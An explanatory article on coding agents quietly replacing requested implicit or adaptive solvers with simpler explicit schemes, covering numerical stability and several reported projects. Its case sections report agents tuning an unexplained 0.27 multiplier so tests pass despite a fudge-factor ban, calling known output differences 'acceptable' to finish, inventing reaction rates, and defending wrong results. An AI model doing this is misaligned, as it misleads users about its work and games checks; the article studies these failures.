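# Simpler numerical solvers substituted for the requested scheme in AI-written simulation code

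## What a numerical scheme is and what it guarantees

Computer simulations of physical systems mostly work by solving differential equations approximately, one small step at a time. Many numerical methods can solve a given equation, and they differ in accuracy, computing time and reliability, so people who commission simulation code often name the method they want. Some of that code now comes from coding agents, which are language models that use tools to write, run and revise code over many steps. An agent may write a program that solves the right equation by a simpler method than the one requested, and the output can still look fine.

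Suppose a chemist wants to simulate the Brusselator, a textbook model of two chemicals that react with each other while they spread across a square. The set-up could come from a tutorial, SciML's *Solving Large Stiff Equations* (SciML is an open-source project that maintains equation solvers in the Julia language): a grid of 32 by 32 points, simulated time from 0 to 11.5, and a solver that is implicit and adjusts its own steps. The chemist asks an agent for exactly that. Back comes a script that runs without errors and draws a map of the concentrations. Its core is this loop:

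```
for n in range(n_steps):
    u = u + dt * rate_of_change(u, t)
    t = t + dt
```

This is explicit Euler, the simplest time-stepping method there is, with a step `dt` that never changes. It is neither implicit nor adaptive.

### Equations, grids and steps

An ordinary differential equation (ODE) gives the rate of change of quantities that depend on time alone. In the form y′ = f(y), y is the current state, which may be one number or a long list of them, and f gives its rate of change. In a partial differential equation (PDE), the unknown also varies in space. The Brusselator is a reaction-diffusion PDE. *Numerically Solving Partial Differential Equations* (Rackauckas, 2020) gives the general form of such equations as u_t = Δu + f(u), where Δu spreads the substance from places with more of it to places with less, and f(u) creates or consumes it at each point.

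A computer cannot store a concentration at every point of a square, so it stores values on a grid. In one dimension, Rackauckas replaces the second derivative at grid point i with (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁)/Δx², where Δx is the grid spacing. Each grid value then has its own ODE, linked to those of its neighbours. The chemist's PDE becomes 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 coupled ODEs.

That formula is an example of finite differences, which replace derivatives with differences between neighbouring grid values. Finite elements divide the region into small cells, often triangles, and build the solution from simple functions that are each nonzero on only a few cells. The equation has to hold in an averaged sense, and the cells can follow a curved boundary. Spectral methods build the solution from functions that extend over the whole region, such as sines and cosines. When the solution is smooth, these methods need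 few functions to reach high accuracy.

The code also advances time in jumps of length h, the time step. The word "scheme" means the whole method for discretising space, advancing time and choosing the steps.

### One step of explicit and implicit Euler

Explicit Euler takes the slope at the present state and follows it for one step:

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h f(yₙ)

Implicit Euler uses the slope at the state where the step will end:

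yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h f(yₙ₊₁)

The formulas differ by one subscript, but in the second the unknown yₙ₊₁ appears on both sides. For f(y) = y² − y³, with yₙ = 0.5 and h = 1, the explicit step is arithmetic and gives 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.625. The implicit step requires solving the cubic equation z = 0.5 + z² − z³ for the new value z, which is about 0.648. In general, an explicit method computes the next state directly from known states, while an implicit method must solve an equation for it at every step.

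For the Brusselator, that equation is a system of 2,048 nonlinear equations in 2,048 unknowns. Solvers usually use a version of Newton's method, which needs the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every rate with respect to every unknown. Much of the SciML tutorial is about reducing the computation this takes. Only 12,288 of the Jacobian's roughly 4.2 million entries can be nonzero, and giving the solver their positions cut the run time from 3.8 seconds to 0.25.

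The explicit scheme is much easier to write than the implicit one. In Driscoll and Braun's *Euler's method*, the body of the explicit scheme's time loop is a single line. The implicit solver in the textbook chapter *Implementation of multistep methods* calls a root-finder inside every step, and according to the chapter, robust code would also have to catch the cases where the root-finder fails. This difference in effort is plausibly one reason agents tend towards explicit loops, though the formulas alone cannot establish that.

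### Error, order, stability

The local error is the error made in a single step that starts from the exact solution. Driscoll and Braun use a Taylor series to show that, for explicit Euler with step size h, this error is ½h²u″ to leading order, so halving the step divides it by about four. The global error, which is what the user cares about, is the difference between the computed and true solutions after many steps. Reaching a fixed time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/h, and each contributes an error proportional to h², so the global error shrinks in proportion to h.

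A scheme's order of convergence is the power p for which the error shrinks like hᵖ as the step size h decreases. Both Euler methods have order one. Driscoll and Braun solved the test equation u′ = sin((u + t)²) from t = 0 to 4 with explicit Euler and measured an error of 0.030 with 50 steps and 0.0027 with 500. In *Implementation of multistep methods*, a fourth-order explicit method applied to the same equation had an error of 0.0063 with 40 steps and 0.0000011 with 400.

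A scheme's order describes how its error shrinks as the step gets smaller, but it doesn't determine how large the error is at a given step. Driscoll and Braun prove a bound on the global error that equals a constant times hᵖ, and the constant can grow exponentially with the length of the run.

A method's order also does not guarantee that it works. SciML's lecture notes *Numerical Methods for Stiff ODEs and Differential-Algebraic Equations* illustrate this with the equation y′ = αy, whose solution decays to zero when α is negative. Each step of size h multiplies y by 1 + hα in explicit Euler and by 1/(1 − hα) in implicit Euler. With α = −50 and h = 0.1, the true factor is about 0.007, the implicit factor is 1/6 and the explicit factor is −4. The implicit answer is inaccurate but decays, as it should, whereas the explicit answer flips sign and quadruples in size at every step. A scheme's stability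 limit is the largest step size at which errors do not grow from step to step. Here the limit is 0.04 for explicit Euler, while implicit Euler has no limit on a decaying problem.

Numerical analysts call a problem stiff when stability, rather than accuracy, forces an explicit method to take very small steps. The textbook chapter *Stiffness* treats this as a matter of degree. The usual cause is a mixture of fast and slow processes, where the fast one has settled but still limits the step size. Diffusion on a fine grid can produce the same effect by itself. With the tutorial's settings, the chemist's loop would need more than 440,000 steps, each smaller than roughly 0.000026.

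Research codes often have to model processes with very different timescales. *UCLCHEM 4.0* (2026) describes a program for the chemistry of interstellar gas and dust, in which reaction timescales differ by orders of magnitude. The program uses the DVODE solver with backward differentiation formulas (BDF), a family of implicit methods. DVODE adjusts its step size and order to meet the user's error tolerances.

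Setting the step that way is adaptive step control, and Driscoll and Braun, in *Adaptive Runge–Kutta*, lay out the procedure:

1. Take the same step with two methods, one of order p and one of order p + 1.
2. Treat the difference E between the two results as an estimate of the local error.
3. If E is within the tolerance ε, accept the step. If not, reject it and try again from the same place.
4. Either way, multiply the step size by about (ε/E)^(1/(p+1)) for the next attempt.

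The tolerance is "a target, not a guarantee", as Driscoll and Braun put it, because the procedure controls the estimated error in each step, not the global error.

The two properties the chemist asked for protect against different problems. An adaptive explicit solver on a stiff problem keeps rejecting steps and shrinking them, so the user normally waits longer but still gets a usable answer. On another reaction-diffusion system, Rackauckas measured 645 milliseconds for an adaptive explicit solver and 33 milliseconds for an implicit BDF solver. A fixed-step explicit loop doesn't shorten its steps, so if the step is too long, the program keeps running and produces wrong numbers.

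### The equivalence theorem, and what one good run shows

The classic statement of what a scheme can guarantee is a theorem that Lax and Richtmyer (1956), in *Survey of the Stability of Linear Finite Difference Equations*, proved about calculations on finer and finer grids. It connects three properties:

- A scheme is consistent if its discrete equations approach the differential equation as the grid spacing and time step shrink.
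- It is stable if, over a fixed stretch of simulated time, there is one ceiling on how much it can amplify any starting data, however fine the grid becomes.
- It is convergent if the computed solution approaches the true one as the grid becomes finer, whatever the starting data.

The theorem also needs the problem to be well-posed, which means roughly that it has a unique solution and that a small change in the starting data changes the solution only slightly. A consistent scheme applied to a well-posed linear problem converges if and only if it is stable.

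A consistent, stable scheme converges because each step adds only a small error and the stability bound limits how much later steps can magnify it. The total error stays within a fixed multiple of the errors added along the way, which vanish as the grid becomes finer. Conversely, a scheme that amplifies some starting data without limit cannot converge to a true solution that stays finite. So a numerical analyst can establish convergence by checking consistency and stability, without knowing the true solution.

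The theorem covers only linear problems, so it does not apply to the Brusselator, which contains the product U²V. The lecture notes *Convergence theory* contrast this with ODEs, where a comparable theory holds for a wide range of nonlinear problems. People apply the linear stability tests to nonlinear PDEs anyway. Lax and Richtmyer had already noted this in 1956, adding "so far apparently without misfortune".

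Stability and convergence, in this sense, are properties of a sequence of ever finer runs. The chemist has one run from that sequence and one picture, which can look right for several reasons even when the scheme is unsuitable for the problem.

A run may end before an instability has grown large enough to see. *Convergence theory* demonstrates this with explicit Euler on the plain diffusion equation, starting from a smooth bump on 100 grid points, with a step 20% over the stability limit. The fastest-growing error is a sawtooth that alternates from one grid point to the next and grows by a factor of 1.4 per step. It starts from rounding error, at around 10⁻¹⁶, so it needs about 110 steps to reach the size of the solution. After 50 steps it is still around two billionths, too small to see on a plot. Lax and Richtmyer noted that an unstable scheme can in principle converge for specially chosen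 starting data, but that rounding error will usually prevent this.

A test run may also stop before the hard part of the problem. The solution of u′ = u² − u³ with a starting value of 0.005 changes very little until about t = 200 and then rises quickly to 1. *Implementation of multistep methods* applies a fourth-order explicit method to this equation, using 200 steps to cover t = 0 to 400. The method follows the solution for about 100 steps and then produces 1.4, −3.3, 214 and about −45 million in succession. A second-order implicit method completes the run successfully with the same 200 steps. Testing the explicit code only up to t = 200 would have missed the failure.

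Blow-up is visible, but a stable scheme with too long a step can produce a smooth, plausible curve with a significant error. LibreTexts' *Forward Euler method* applies explicit Euler to the logistic equation, which models a population that grows and then levels off. The computed curve reaches the right plateau but lags behind the true one during the growth phase, so it gives the correct final population but the wrong timing for the growth.

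### Bug, silent substitution, disclosed departure, free choice

Unexpected behavior in code usually has one of four causes. These can produce identical output, but they call for different responses.

| | Did the user name a method? | What the code does | What the agent tells the user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug in the right method | Yes | Attempts that method, with a mistake in it | Usually nothing, since the agent has not noticed |
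| Silent substitution | Yes | Runs a different scheme | Nothing, or that this is the requested method |
| Disclosed departure | Yes | Runs a different scheme | That the scheme differs, in a place the user will see |
| Free choice | No | Runs whatever the agent picked | Optional, though useful |

The chemist's loop is a silent substitution if the agent delivers it without telling the user about the change, and a disclosed departure if the agent's reply opens by explaining that the script uses fixed explicit steps. "Silent" describes what the user learns, not what the agent intended. A comment deep in a source file that the user has no reason to open does not count as disclosure.

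The same project can contain both bugs and departures from the requested scheme. In *LLM-Assisted Generation of Transparent, Open-Source Multiphysics Models of Electrochemical Devices*, Castro, Schuchert and colleagues (2026) had agents build a reactor model from a detailed written specification. In five of six early builds, the agents gave a boundary flux the wrong sign because the specification had not fixed the sign convention. This was a bug because the numerical method was the intended one, and the solver's failure to converge exposed it. Other bugs don't prevent convergence. An early version of the same specification contained two conflicting formulas for a diffusion coefficient, 3.54-fold apart, and no agent mentioned the conflict. With the wrong formula, a sound scheme will converge to the solution of the wrong equation.

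The agents in that project also left out two solver components that the specification required. They recorded their reasons in the build notes, which amount to disclosure only if the person in charge reads them. Castro and colleagues call the omissions "deliberate, documented deviations". Both concerned the linear algebra inside each solve, not the scheme itself, and the computed curves did not change.

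Free choice, where the user names no method, is the case people most often mistake for a substitution. The documentation of SciPy, the standard scientific library for Python, recommends implicit methods for stiff problems but advises users who are unsure to try RK45, an explicit adaptive method, first. An agent that picks RK45 when the user named no method has followed this advice. The choice may be a poor one for the problem, and the user may have good grounds to reject the code, but the agent has not departed from any instruction. A request can also leave only part of the choice open. If the chemist asks only for "an implicit solver", BDF and implicit Euler both satisfy the request, and explicit Euler does not.

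A bug can be hard to distinguish from a substitution, because the explicit and implicit Euler formulas differ by one subscript. In the derivation of implicit Euler in SciML's lecture notes, one line has uₙ where uₙ₊₁ belongs, and the next line corrects it without comment. The same typing error in a program would make a function named `implicit_euler` take explicit steps, and its user would get a different scheme without being told.

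## Recorded cases of AI agents departing from a specified method

The chemist's explicit loop is an invented example. The closest recorded case comes from the reactor project of Castro and colleagues, in which AI agents omitted two solver components. This case is milder because the agents disclosed the omissions and no integrator was involved. It is also unusually well documented, because the team kept a record of the agents' reasons and measured the effects of the omissions.

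### Two required components that no build contained

The reactor model describes a porous electrode that converts carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. It is a steady-state model, so its concentrations, pressures and voltages don't change with time, and it has no integrator that an agent could replace. Newton's method finds the full model's 1,480 unknowns by repeatedly computing the Jacobian at the current guess and solving a linear system with that matrix to get a better guess.

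The guide covered both operations. It required an analytical block Jacobian, for which the programmer derives each derivative's formula by hand and groups the formulas into blocks. An earlier version also specified MUMPS, an open-source program for solving large linear systems whose matrices are mostly zeros. A checklist marked every solver component as mandatory, but builds included the hand-derived Jacobian or MUMPS only when a person explicitly told the agent to add them for a speed test.

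For the Jacobian, the agents instead used automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each arithmetic operation as the program runs. It takes a few lines of code and gives derivatives that are correct to machine precision. For the linear systems, they used UMFPACK, a solver that comes with the Julia language. The agents explained in their notes that hand-derived formulas can contain unnoticed mistakes, and that they expected UMFPACK to offer similar speed without the work of installing MUMPS. Installing MUMPS did take work, since it has no working native Windows package and the team had to run its own timing tests under a Linux layer.

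The guide's wording also played a part. It called the two components "performance multipliers", and according to Castro and colleagues, the agents took that label literally. A component that only makes the program faster is easy to treat as optional, even if the checklist requires it.

The agents were right about the consequences of their substitutions. The team compared several combinations of Jacobian and linear solver on a version with about 20,000 unknowns, and every combination produced the same current-voltage curve. The replacements were at least as fast as the specified components, so the team adopted them in its final solver.

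The curve didn't change because Newton's method stops when the current guess satisfies the model's equations closely enough. The Jacobian and the linear solver affect how quickly it gets there, but they don't change the equations. Replacing implicit Euler with explicit Euler does change the discrete equations, so the good outcome here is little evidence that swapping the integrator would be harmless.

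Castro and colleagues nevertheless call the episode a cautionary tale. They warn that frontier agents often choose simpler implementations they consider equivalent and more efficient, unless a person gives explicit instructions and checks the result. They are generalising from one project, though the pattern held across all its builds. It is more worrying that the agents themselves decided the components were interchangeable, while the team supplied the benchmark that confirmed it.

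### Four planted errors, one of which a fit concealed

The same project tested the opposite case, in which the agent follows instructions that are wrong. Castro and colleagues made four copies of the guide and put one error in each. They told the agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to implement the guide exactly and to log any discrepancy they noticed. A human reviewer looked at the plots after each stage but did not read the code.

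| Error planted in the guide | Effect on the run | Did the agent find it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed sign in a boundary condition | The solver failed outright | Yes, unaided |
| Missing term in a conservation law | The Jacobian became singular, so the linear system had no unique solution | Yes, after a hint |
| Missing correction for diffusion through porous material | Every stage converged | No |
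| Wrong units in an empirical formula | Transport coefficients came out about thirty times too large | Yes, unaided |

The severity of an error did not predict whether the agent would find it. The missing conservation term produced an obvious symptom, but the agent still needed help. Whether the guide contradicted itself mattered more. For example, the reversed sign conflicted with an equation elsewhere in the guide.

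The team had removed the diffusion correction from every formula, example and derived number, so the agent had no contradiction to find. The model conserved electric charge to about two parts in a hundred billion. One diagnostic, a voltage drop in the liquid, looked odd because it was at the bottom edge of the expected range. The agent dismissed this as an effect of the model's conductivity, which the same error had inflated.

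The fitting step then adjusted the reaction parameters until the model matched experimental data. Because diffusion was too fast, the fit compensated by lowering the exchange current density, a measure of how readily the electrode reaction runs. The fitted value was 41% below that of every other build, but the model still reproduced the measured curve.

This was an error in the physics, and the agent had obeyed its instructions. The same danger probably applies to numerical schemes, though this is an inference from numerical analysis that the project did not test. A crude scheme can smear out a sharp concentration front much as extra diffusion would. If the user then fits the diffusion coefficient to data, the plot can match even though the fitted value is too low, because the smearing makes up for the missing diffusion.

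### False methane loss and coverage above 100%

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) documents a project with more numerical trouble. A researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used GPT and Claude to simulate graphene growth on copper foil, a process in which gas containing methane flows through a hot, low-pressure furnace and deposits carbon on the copper. The researcher worked in MOOSE, an open-source finite-element platform, and added the physics in six stages. The record covers 71 prompts by one person, who also classified the failures, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often.

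The most instructive failure concerned how the gas carries methane along. Between the inlet and the heated zone, the temperature rises from 300 to 1,273 kelvin and the gas density falls about fourfold. With ρ for density, u for velocity and Y for the methane fraction, the correct transport term is ∇·(ρuY). Both assistants initially picked a ready-made component for incompressible flow, which computes ∇·(uY). Expanding the two terms shows the difference:

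∇·(ρuY) = ρu·∇Y + Y∇·(ρu)

∇·(uY) = u·∇Y + Y∇·u

In a steady flow, conservation of mass makes ∇·(ρu) zero, so evenly mixed methane stays evenly mixed. But the gas expands as it heats, so ∇·u is not zero. It reaches about 100 per second in this furnace, and the leftover term Y∇·u removes methane where there is no reaction.

The false methane loss looked like consumption by chemical reactions. In one version, it was less than 1% and centred on the copper, where real growth would consume methane. In another, an attempt to suppress the artefact had effectively removed transport by the flow, and methane dropped to about 27% of its inlet value. After the correction, methane differed by less than 0.01% between inlet and outlet in a run with the reactions switched off.

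Whether such a failure comes from the scheme or the physics depends on what would happen to the error as the grid spacing and time step shrink towards zero. The error of a consistent, stable scheme shrinks with them, but the error from a wrong equation remains, as it would have with the methane equation here. This test sorts the main failures as follows.

| Failure | Assistant | Scheme or physics |
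| --- | --- | --- |
| Transport term without density, causing false methane loss | Both | Physics |
| Explicit integration that let surface coverage exceed 1 | Claude | Scheme |
| Flow frozen while the code solved methane transport separately | Claude | Scheme |
| Time step that grew too quickly, making methane oscillate | Claude | Scheme |
| Diffusion term without density | Claude | Physics |
| Approximation for small density changes, used across 970 kelvin | GPT | Physics |
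| Inlet velocity of 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45 | GPT | Physics (a parameter) |
| Faulty surface reactions, defended through three revisions | Claude | Physics |

Surface coverage, θ, is the fraction of the copper that graphene has covered, so it can't exceed 1. The simplest equation for its rate of change is dθ/dt = a(1 − θ) − bθ, where a is the rate of deposition and b the rate at which hydrogen etches the graphene away. One explicit Euler step of length h from a bare surface gives θ = ha, which is more than 1 if h exceeds 1/a. Chiang and He record that the fix was a semi-implicit update. If the θ on the right-hand side takes its new value, the step gives (θ + ha)/(1 + h(a + b)), which stays between 0 and 1 for any step length.

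This is the only recorded case in the two projects described so far of an agent's explicit integration causing an impossible result. None of the instructions that Chiang and He list named an integrator for the coverage equation, so Claude was free to choose one and chose badly, rather than substituting a simpler method for a requested one.

The frozen flow field is another numerical simplification. Solving coupled equations one after another, known as operator splitting, is a standard technique, but here it removed the coupling between the flow and the methane. The methane gradient failed to develop properly, and the coverage looked stable. Solving the equations together fixed the problem.

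Only the faulty diffusion term is clearly recorded as going against an instruction. The researcher had told Claude to use conservative transport for the methane. In the directive as Chiang and He give it, the researcher wrote out the term for transport by the flow but not the diffusion term, and Claude's diffusion term was missing the density.

The last failure in the table concerns how Claude explained wrong results. Its first version of the surface reactions left out the factor (1 − θ), which slows growth as the surface fills. A later revision hard-coded a concentration and used inconsistent units. In the third, an inverted density formula drove coverage to 0.985 within half a second, roughly 200 times too fast. Each time, Claude argued that the result was expected at a low Damköhler number, the ratio of reaction speed to transport speed. When the researcher questioned the third result,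 Claude gave a more elaborate version of the same argument.

That third run converged, kept its coverage between 0 and 1, and had an almost perfect mass balance. A manual audit of the equations found the faults. None of them concerned the scheme, but a user who asks an agent whether its solver is really implicit relies on the same kind of answer.

### A simpler code path and a tuned constant

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes 57 sessions in which a physicist supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The task was to write a program that predicts how galaxies cluster and matches an established reference program. The new program evaluates integrals rather than stepping a differential equation through time, so it had no time integrator to swap, but the case shows what happened after an agent had settled on a simpler method.

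Early on, the agent studied the reference program and found two code paths. The simpler path treats a smoothing effect as the same in every direction, while the other varies it with the angle to the observer's line of sight. The agent chose the simpler path. This broke no instruction, and Nguyen considers it reasonable given the test configuration.

After 24 sessions, the three results that don't depend on direction were accurate to better than 1%, but the six that do were off by 8% to 86%. The agent spent the next 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, and each fix improved one result while making another worse. No set of coefficients could have worked, because the simpler path could not represent the direction-dependent smoothing. During this work, the physicist suggested that the whole structure might be wrong and asked the agent to reconsider it, but the agent reaffirmed its design and went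 back to the coefficients. Once the physicist named the missing effect, the agent rebuilt the calculation in one session and the errors fell to 1–2%.

Two results still failed. The agent added a multiplier to one term, searched the values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine results within 1% of the reference. All tests then passed, and it committed the change. The project's written rules had banned "fudge factors" from the start, but the agent presented the multiplier as a free parameter in an existing formula. The value 0.27 corresponds to nothing in the theory. The agent had tuned it at the cosmological settings used in the tests, and Nguyen expects it to give wrong predictions at others. The physicist asked what the number stood for, and three lines of correct code replaced it in the same session.

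This is one project with one supervisor, and the agent resolved ten of the fifteen documented issues without help. The episode suggests that an agent writing simulation code can spend a long time on careful repairs and still leave an unsuitable method in place. An agent might also tune a damping coefficient until a crude solver matches the only reference curve it has and so passes the test. This last point is an inference, since the galaxy code contained no such solver.

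### What developers report

Developers who work with agents every day describe similar behaviour, mostly in software that does not solve differential equations. The largest collection of these accounts is *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, an OpenAI field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues with eight case studies, mostly from biology. The contributors wrote their own accounts after the projects had ended, and OpenAI did not replicate every result.

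The recorded case closest to a method swap involves svb, an integer compression library. Its developer, James Ferguson, reports that the AI agent repeatedly tried to implement simplified, incorrect methods and needed continual steering back to the specification. Ferguson caught these attempts by reading the code at each iteration. The agent's tests did not expose them because the tests passed and looked plausible but were not valid.

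Agents rewriting bayesm.HART, a statistical package that estimates how preferences differ between people, made a substitution similar to replacing adaptive steps with fixed ones. The original package pulls uncertain estimates towards zero by an amount that adapts to each coefficient's scale, but the agents' first version used one constant for all of them. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with those of the original, yet 11 of the 14 coefficients had averages outside the agreed tolerance. The developers tried tighter and looser constants and concluded that no single value could suit every coefficient.

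Philip Ewels used agents to combine 15 quality-control tools for genetic data into one program, whose output differed from that of the original tools in small numerical details. According to Ewels, the agent nearly always knew about these differences, but to finish the task it would drift from the original prompts and declare the differences "scientifically valid" or "acceptable".

Another of the eight projects did not fit this pattern. With essentially no human help after the first prompt, an agent sped up a program that simulates DNA sequencing data, and the output stayed identical byte for byte. The agent had an exact target to check against. Li and colleagues found that agents were most effective when the user could compare the result with an external reference, which a new simulation often lacks.

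The maintainers of SciML, the Julia project behind the chemist's tutorial, have published their own examples. In *The use of Claude Code in SciML repos*, Rackauckas (2025) describes asking Claude to write benchmarks from five standard test problems for differential-algebraic equations, which combine differential equations with constraints that must hold at every moment. After earlier attempts failed, Rackauckas told the agent to translate the existing Fortran code directly. For one chemistry problem, the agent wrote code for the first 11 chemical species, then added the comment "simplified generic chemistry" and gave the other 55 species invented loss rates, such as 0.00001 times the current amount.

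That change affected the equations, not the integrator. It could still invalidate a test of integrators, because it discards any fast reactions among those 55 species, and such reactions are the usual cause of stiffness in chemistry problems. The comment in the code was accurate, but a user who looked only at the plots would not have seen it. Rackauckas merged one of the five problems, after rewriting part of it.

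Those attempts date from July 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. Sergey Feldman, a contributor to the OpenAI report, abandoned an attempt in early 2025 to move an immunology program to a new software library. Agents completed the job in 2026, and Feldman judged that it had been practically impossible before Claude Opus 4.5 or an equivalent GPT model. The Rackauckas episode is therefore poor evidence of how often current agents fail. However, Castro and colleagues still saw the tendency to simplify in 2026, with much stronger models.

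SciML's developers now give agents less choice. A maintainer's blog post, *What Agentic AI “Vibe Coding” In The Hands Of Actual Programmers / Engineers*, reproduces a prompt for work on a stiff solver. The prompt directs the agent to the exact code involved and to a similar solver as an example.

### No study counts swapped integrators

No published study appears to measure how often an agent replaces an integrator that the user named. The closest, *SciML Agents* (Gaonkar, Mahoney and Gholami, 2025), tests whether language models choose a suitable solver for an ODE described in plain language. This is a different skill from following a request, since a model that always picks a good stiff solver might still ignore a request for a particular one.

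Another benchmark, *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), checks whether generated solvers run and how accurate and efficient they are. Agents choose the discretisation as part of the task, so there is no specified scheme to check their choice against.

The cases above can't show how often AI agents depart from a specified method. People tend to write up projects in which something interesting happened, and substitutions that nobody notices go unrecorded.

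### When a method can drop out

The cases help locate five points in a project at which an agent might abandon the requested scheme, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Agents have been observed choosing a simpler route during planning, the first stage. In the reactor project, they weighed a hand-derived Jacobian against a few lines of automatic differentiation, and in the galaxy project, the agent picked the simpler code path. It is a reasonable inference that an agent would discard a named integrator in the same way, since an explicit loop takes much less code.

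The second point is installing a dependency. This has also been observed, but only for a linear solver. The agents cited the effort of installing MUMPS as a reason to use something else. Implicit integrators and finite-element methods usually come from external libraries as well. An agent that can't install the library may write its own solver, and the easiest kind to write is explicit. No published case shows an agent doing this with an integrator.

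The third possible cause is a failing nonlinear solve. If the equation solver inside an implicit method doesn't converge, switching to an explicit method makes the error message disappear. This explanation is an inference, and some evidence points the other way. When the reactor model failed to converge, the agents investigated, and in some builds they found the sign error that had caused the failure. Anthropic's *long running Claude*, a guide to long projects with the company's agent, includes a sample log entry in which the agent switches from Tsit5, an explicit method, to Kvaerno5, an implicit one, because the system is too stiff, which would be a disclosed change in the safer direction.

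Failed solves are still a concern for two reasons. First, *AutoPDE* (2026), which presents an agent for solving PDEs, argues that ordinary coding agents leave their numerical strategy implicit in the code, so when a solve fails they can patch the program but have no separate record of the numerical decision to revise. The second is defensive programming. *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025), a guide from the Fred Hutch cancer research centre, warns that Claude tends to write code that falls back on defaults and silently absorbs errors. The guide includes a standing instruction against silent fallbacks.

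A fallback of that kind could change the scheme while the program is running. The script would call the implicit solver first and switch to an explicit loop only if the solver failed. The switch would happen in a harder production run but not in an easy test run. Nobody seems to have documented such a case, but a user would have trouble noticing one.

The fourth point is a time limit or any other pressure to make the code faster. When an OpenAI researcher asked GPT-5.5 to speed up a genome assembler, its early proposals included cutting the number of correction rounds, which suited the small test dataset. Detailed instructions stopped such proposals. *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (2026) explains the underlying risk that an agent will optimise the number it is scored on rather than the scientific result that number represents. By inference, an agent told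 to finish within ten minutes might lengthen the time step, loosen a tolerance or drop the implicit solve.

The last is the final summary, which either discloses a change of method or omits it. The reactor agents recorded their substitutions and their reasons, but Ewels's agent described known differences as acceptable. No published case shows an agent reporting that it used a named integrator when the code ran another. That this could happen is an inference, and a user can check for it only by looking at the code or its behaviour.

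## Explicit steps in place of an implicit solver

There is no published case of an agent replacing an integrator that the user requested by name, so the effect of such a swap on the answer has to be worked out through numerical analysis. For simple problems, this takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### Where the stability limit comes from

The earlier limit of 0.04 for explicit Euler, at a decay rate of 50, is one case of a general rule. For y′ = −Ly, where L is the decay rate (in a larger system, the fastest one present), a step of length h gives

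yₙ₊₁ = yₙ − hLyₙ = (1 − Lh)yₙ

The equation is linear, so the step multiplies any error in yₙ by the same factor, 1 − Lh. The error doesn't grow if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so h can be at most 2/L. In implicit Euler, yₙ₊₁ = yₙ − hLyₙ₊₁, so each step divides errors by 1 + Lh, and they shrink at any step length.

An agent might instead write the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (RK4), which is explicit but far more accurate than explicit Euler at small steps. It evaluates the rate of change four times per step and combines the results. With x = Lh, UCLA's *Regions of Absolute Stability* gives its factor as 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + x⁴/24. Setting this equal to 1 and removing the solution x = 0 leaves x³ − 4x² + 12x − 24 = 0, whose only real root is about 2.785. RK4's limit is therefore about 2.785/L, which is 39% longer than explicit Euler's, but each step takes four times the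 work.

| Method | Factor per step, with x = Lh | Longest stable step | Factor at x = 2.5 | Factor at x = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact solution | e⁻ˣ | – | 0.08 | 0.00005 |
| Explicit Euler | 1 − x | 2/L | −1.5 | −9 |
| RK4 | 1 − x + x²/2 − x³/6 + x⁴/24 | 2.785/L | 0.65 | 291 |
| Implicit Euler | 1/(1 + x) | None | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Trapezoidal rule (implicit) | (1 − x/2)/(1 + x/2) | None | −0.11 | −0.67 |

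When the step size exceeds its stability limit, RK4 fails faster than explicit Euler. A better explicit method is therefore no substitute for an implicit one when the problem is very stiff.

Kiel University's *Stiff sets of differential equations* illustrates how a fast process still limits the step size after it has died away. A user looking at a smooth, slow curve may therefore see no reason for the code to need tiny steps.

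### A test that stops at step 10

Prothero and Robinson introduced a family of test equations that have a smooth known solution and adjustable stiffness, which *Design of DIRK Schemes with High Weak Stage Order* (2022) uses to analyse solver errors. One member of the family is

y′ = −1000(y − cos t) − sin t, with y(0) = 1

The solution is y = cos t. Any departure from the cosine decays at a rate of 1,000, so explicit Euler is stable only up to a step size of h = 0.002. Suppose the user asks for implicit Euler with h = 0.0025, but the agent's code takes explicit steps of the same length. The user's choice of step is sensible because the cosine barely changes in that time.

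Let eₙ be the difference between the computed value and cos t after n steps. Substituting into the explicit formula gives, to a very good approximation,

eₙ₊₁ = −1.5eₙ + ½h² cos tₙ

Each step multiplies the existing error by −1.5 and adds a new error of about 0.000003. Starting from zero, the error reaches 0.00007 after 10 steps, 0.004 after 20, 0.24 after 30 and nearly 14 after 40, where the true solution is 0.995.

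With explicit steps, a test that allows an error of 0.001 passes after 10 or 16 steps but fails after 17. Implicit Euler also adds an error of about 0.000003 per step, but each step divides the existing error by 3.5, so the total settles at 0.00000125.

The starting value also matters. A University of Washington notebook for a numerical methods course, *Test some numerical methods on a stiff scalar problem* (2019), solves the same equation with 10 in place of 1,000. With 95 explicit Euler steps from t = 0 to 6π, the factor is −0.98, which is only just stable. The plot looks fine if the run starts on the cosine. If it starts at y = 0, the exact solution jumps quickly to the cosine, but the computed curve swings above and below it for a long time. With 93 steps, the swings grow. Starting on the smooth solution is natural for a test because the exact answer is then so simple, but it is also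 the choice least likely to reveal the problem.

### Refining the grid in the heat equation

The heat equation, u_t = a u_xx, describes how temperature u spreads along a rod with diffusion coefficient a. Crank–Nicolson, a common implicit method for solving it, averages the diffusion term over the old and new states. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give a single formula that covers this method and both Euler methods. A weight of 1 on the old state gives explicit Euler, 0 gives implicit Euler and ½ gives Crank–Nicolson, so changing one constant in code built around that formula would swap the scheme.

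With grid spacing dx and time step dt, the explicit version is

uᵢⁿ⁺¹ = uᵢⁿ + r(uᵢ₋₁ⁿ − 2uᵢⁿ + uᵢ₊₁ⁿ), where r = a dt/dx²

The sawtooth is again the most dangerous error. If its value at one grid point is s, both neighbours have the value −s, and the bracket equals −4s. Each step therefore multiplies the sawtooth by 1 − 4r, which stays between −1 and 1 only if r is at most ½. *Finite Difference Methods* (Strang, 2006) derives the same limit from the decay rates of the grid equations. For a = 1, the fastest rate is about 4/dx², and substituting it for L in dt ≤ 2/L gives dt ≤ dx²/2.

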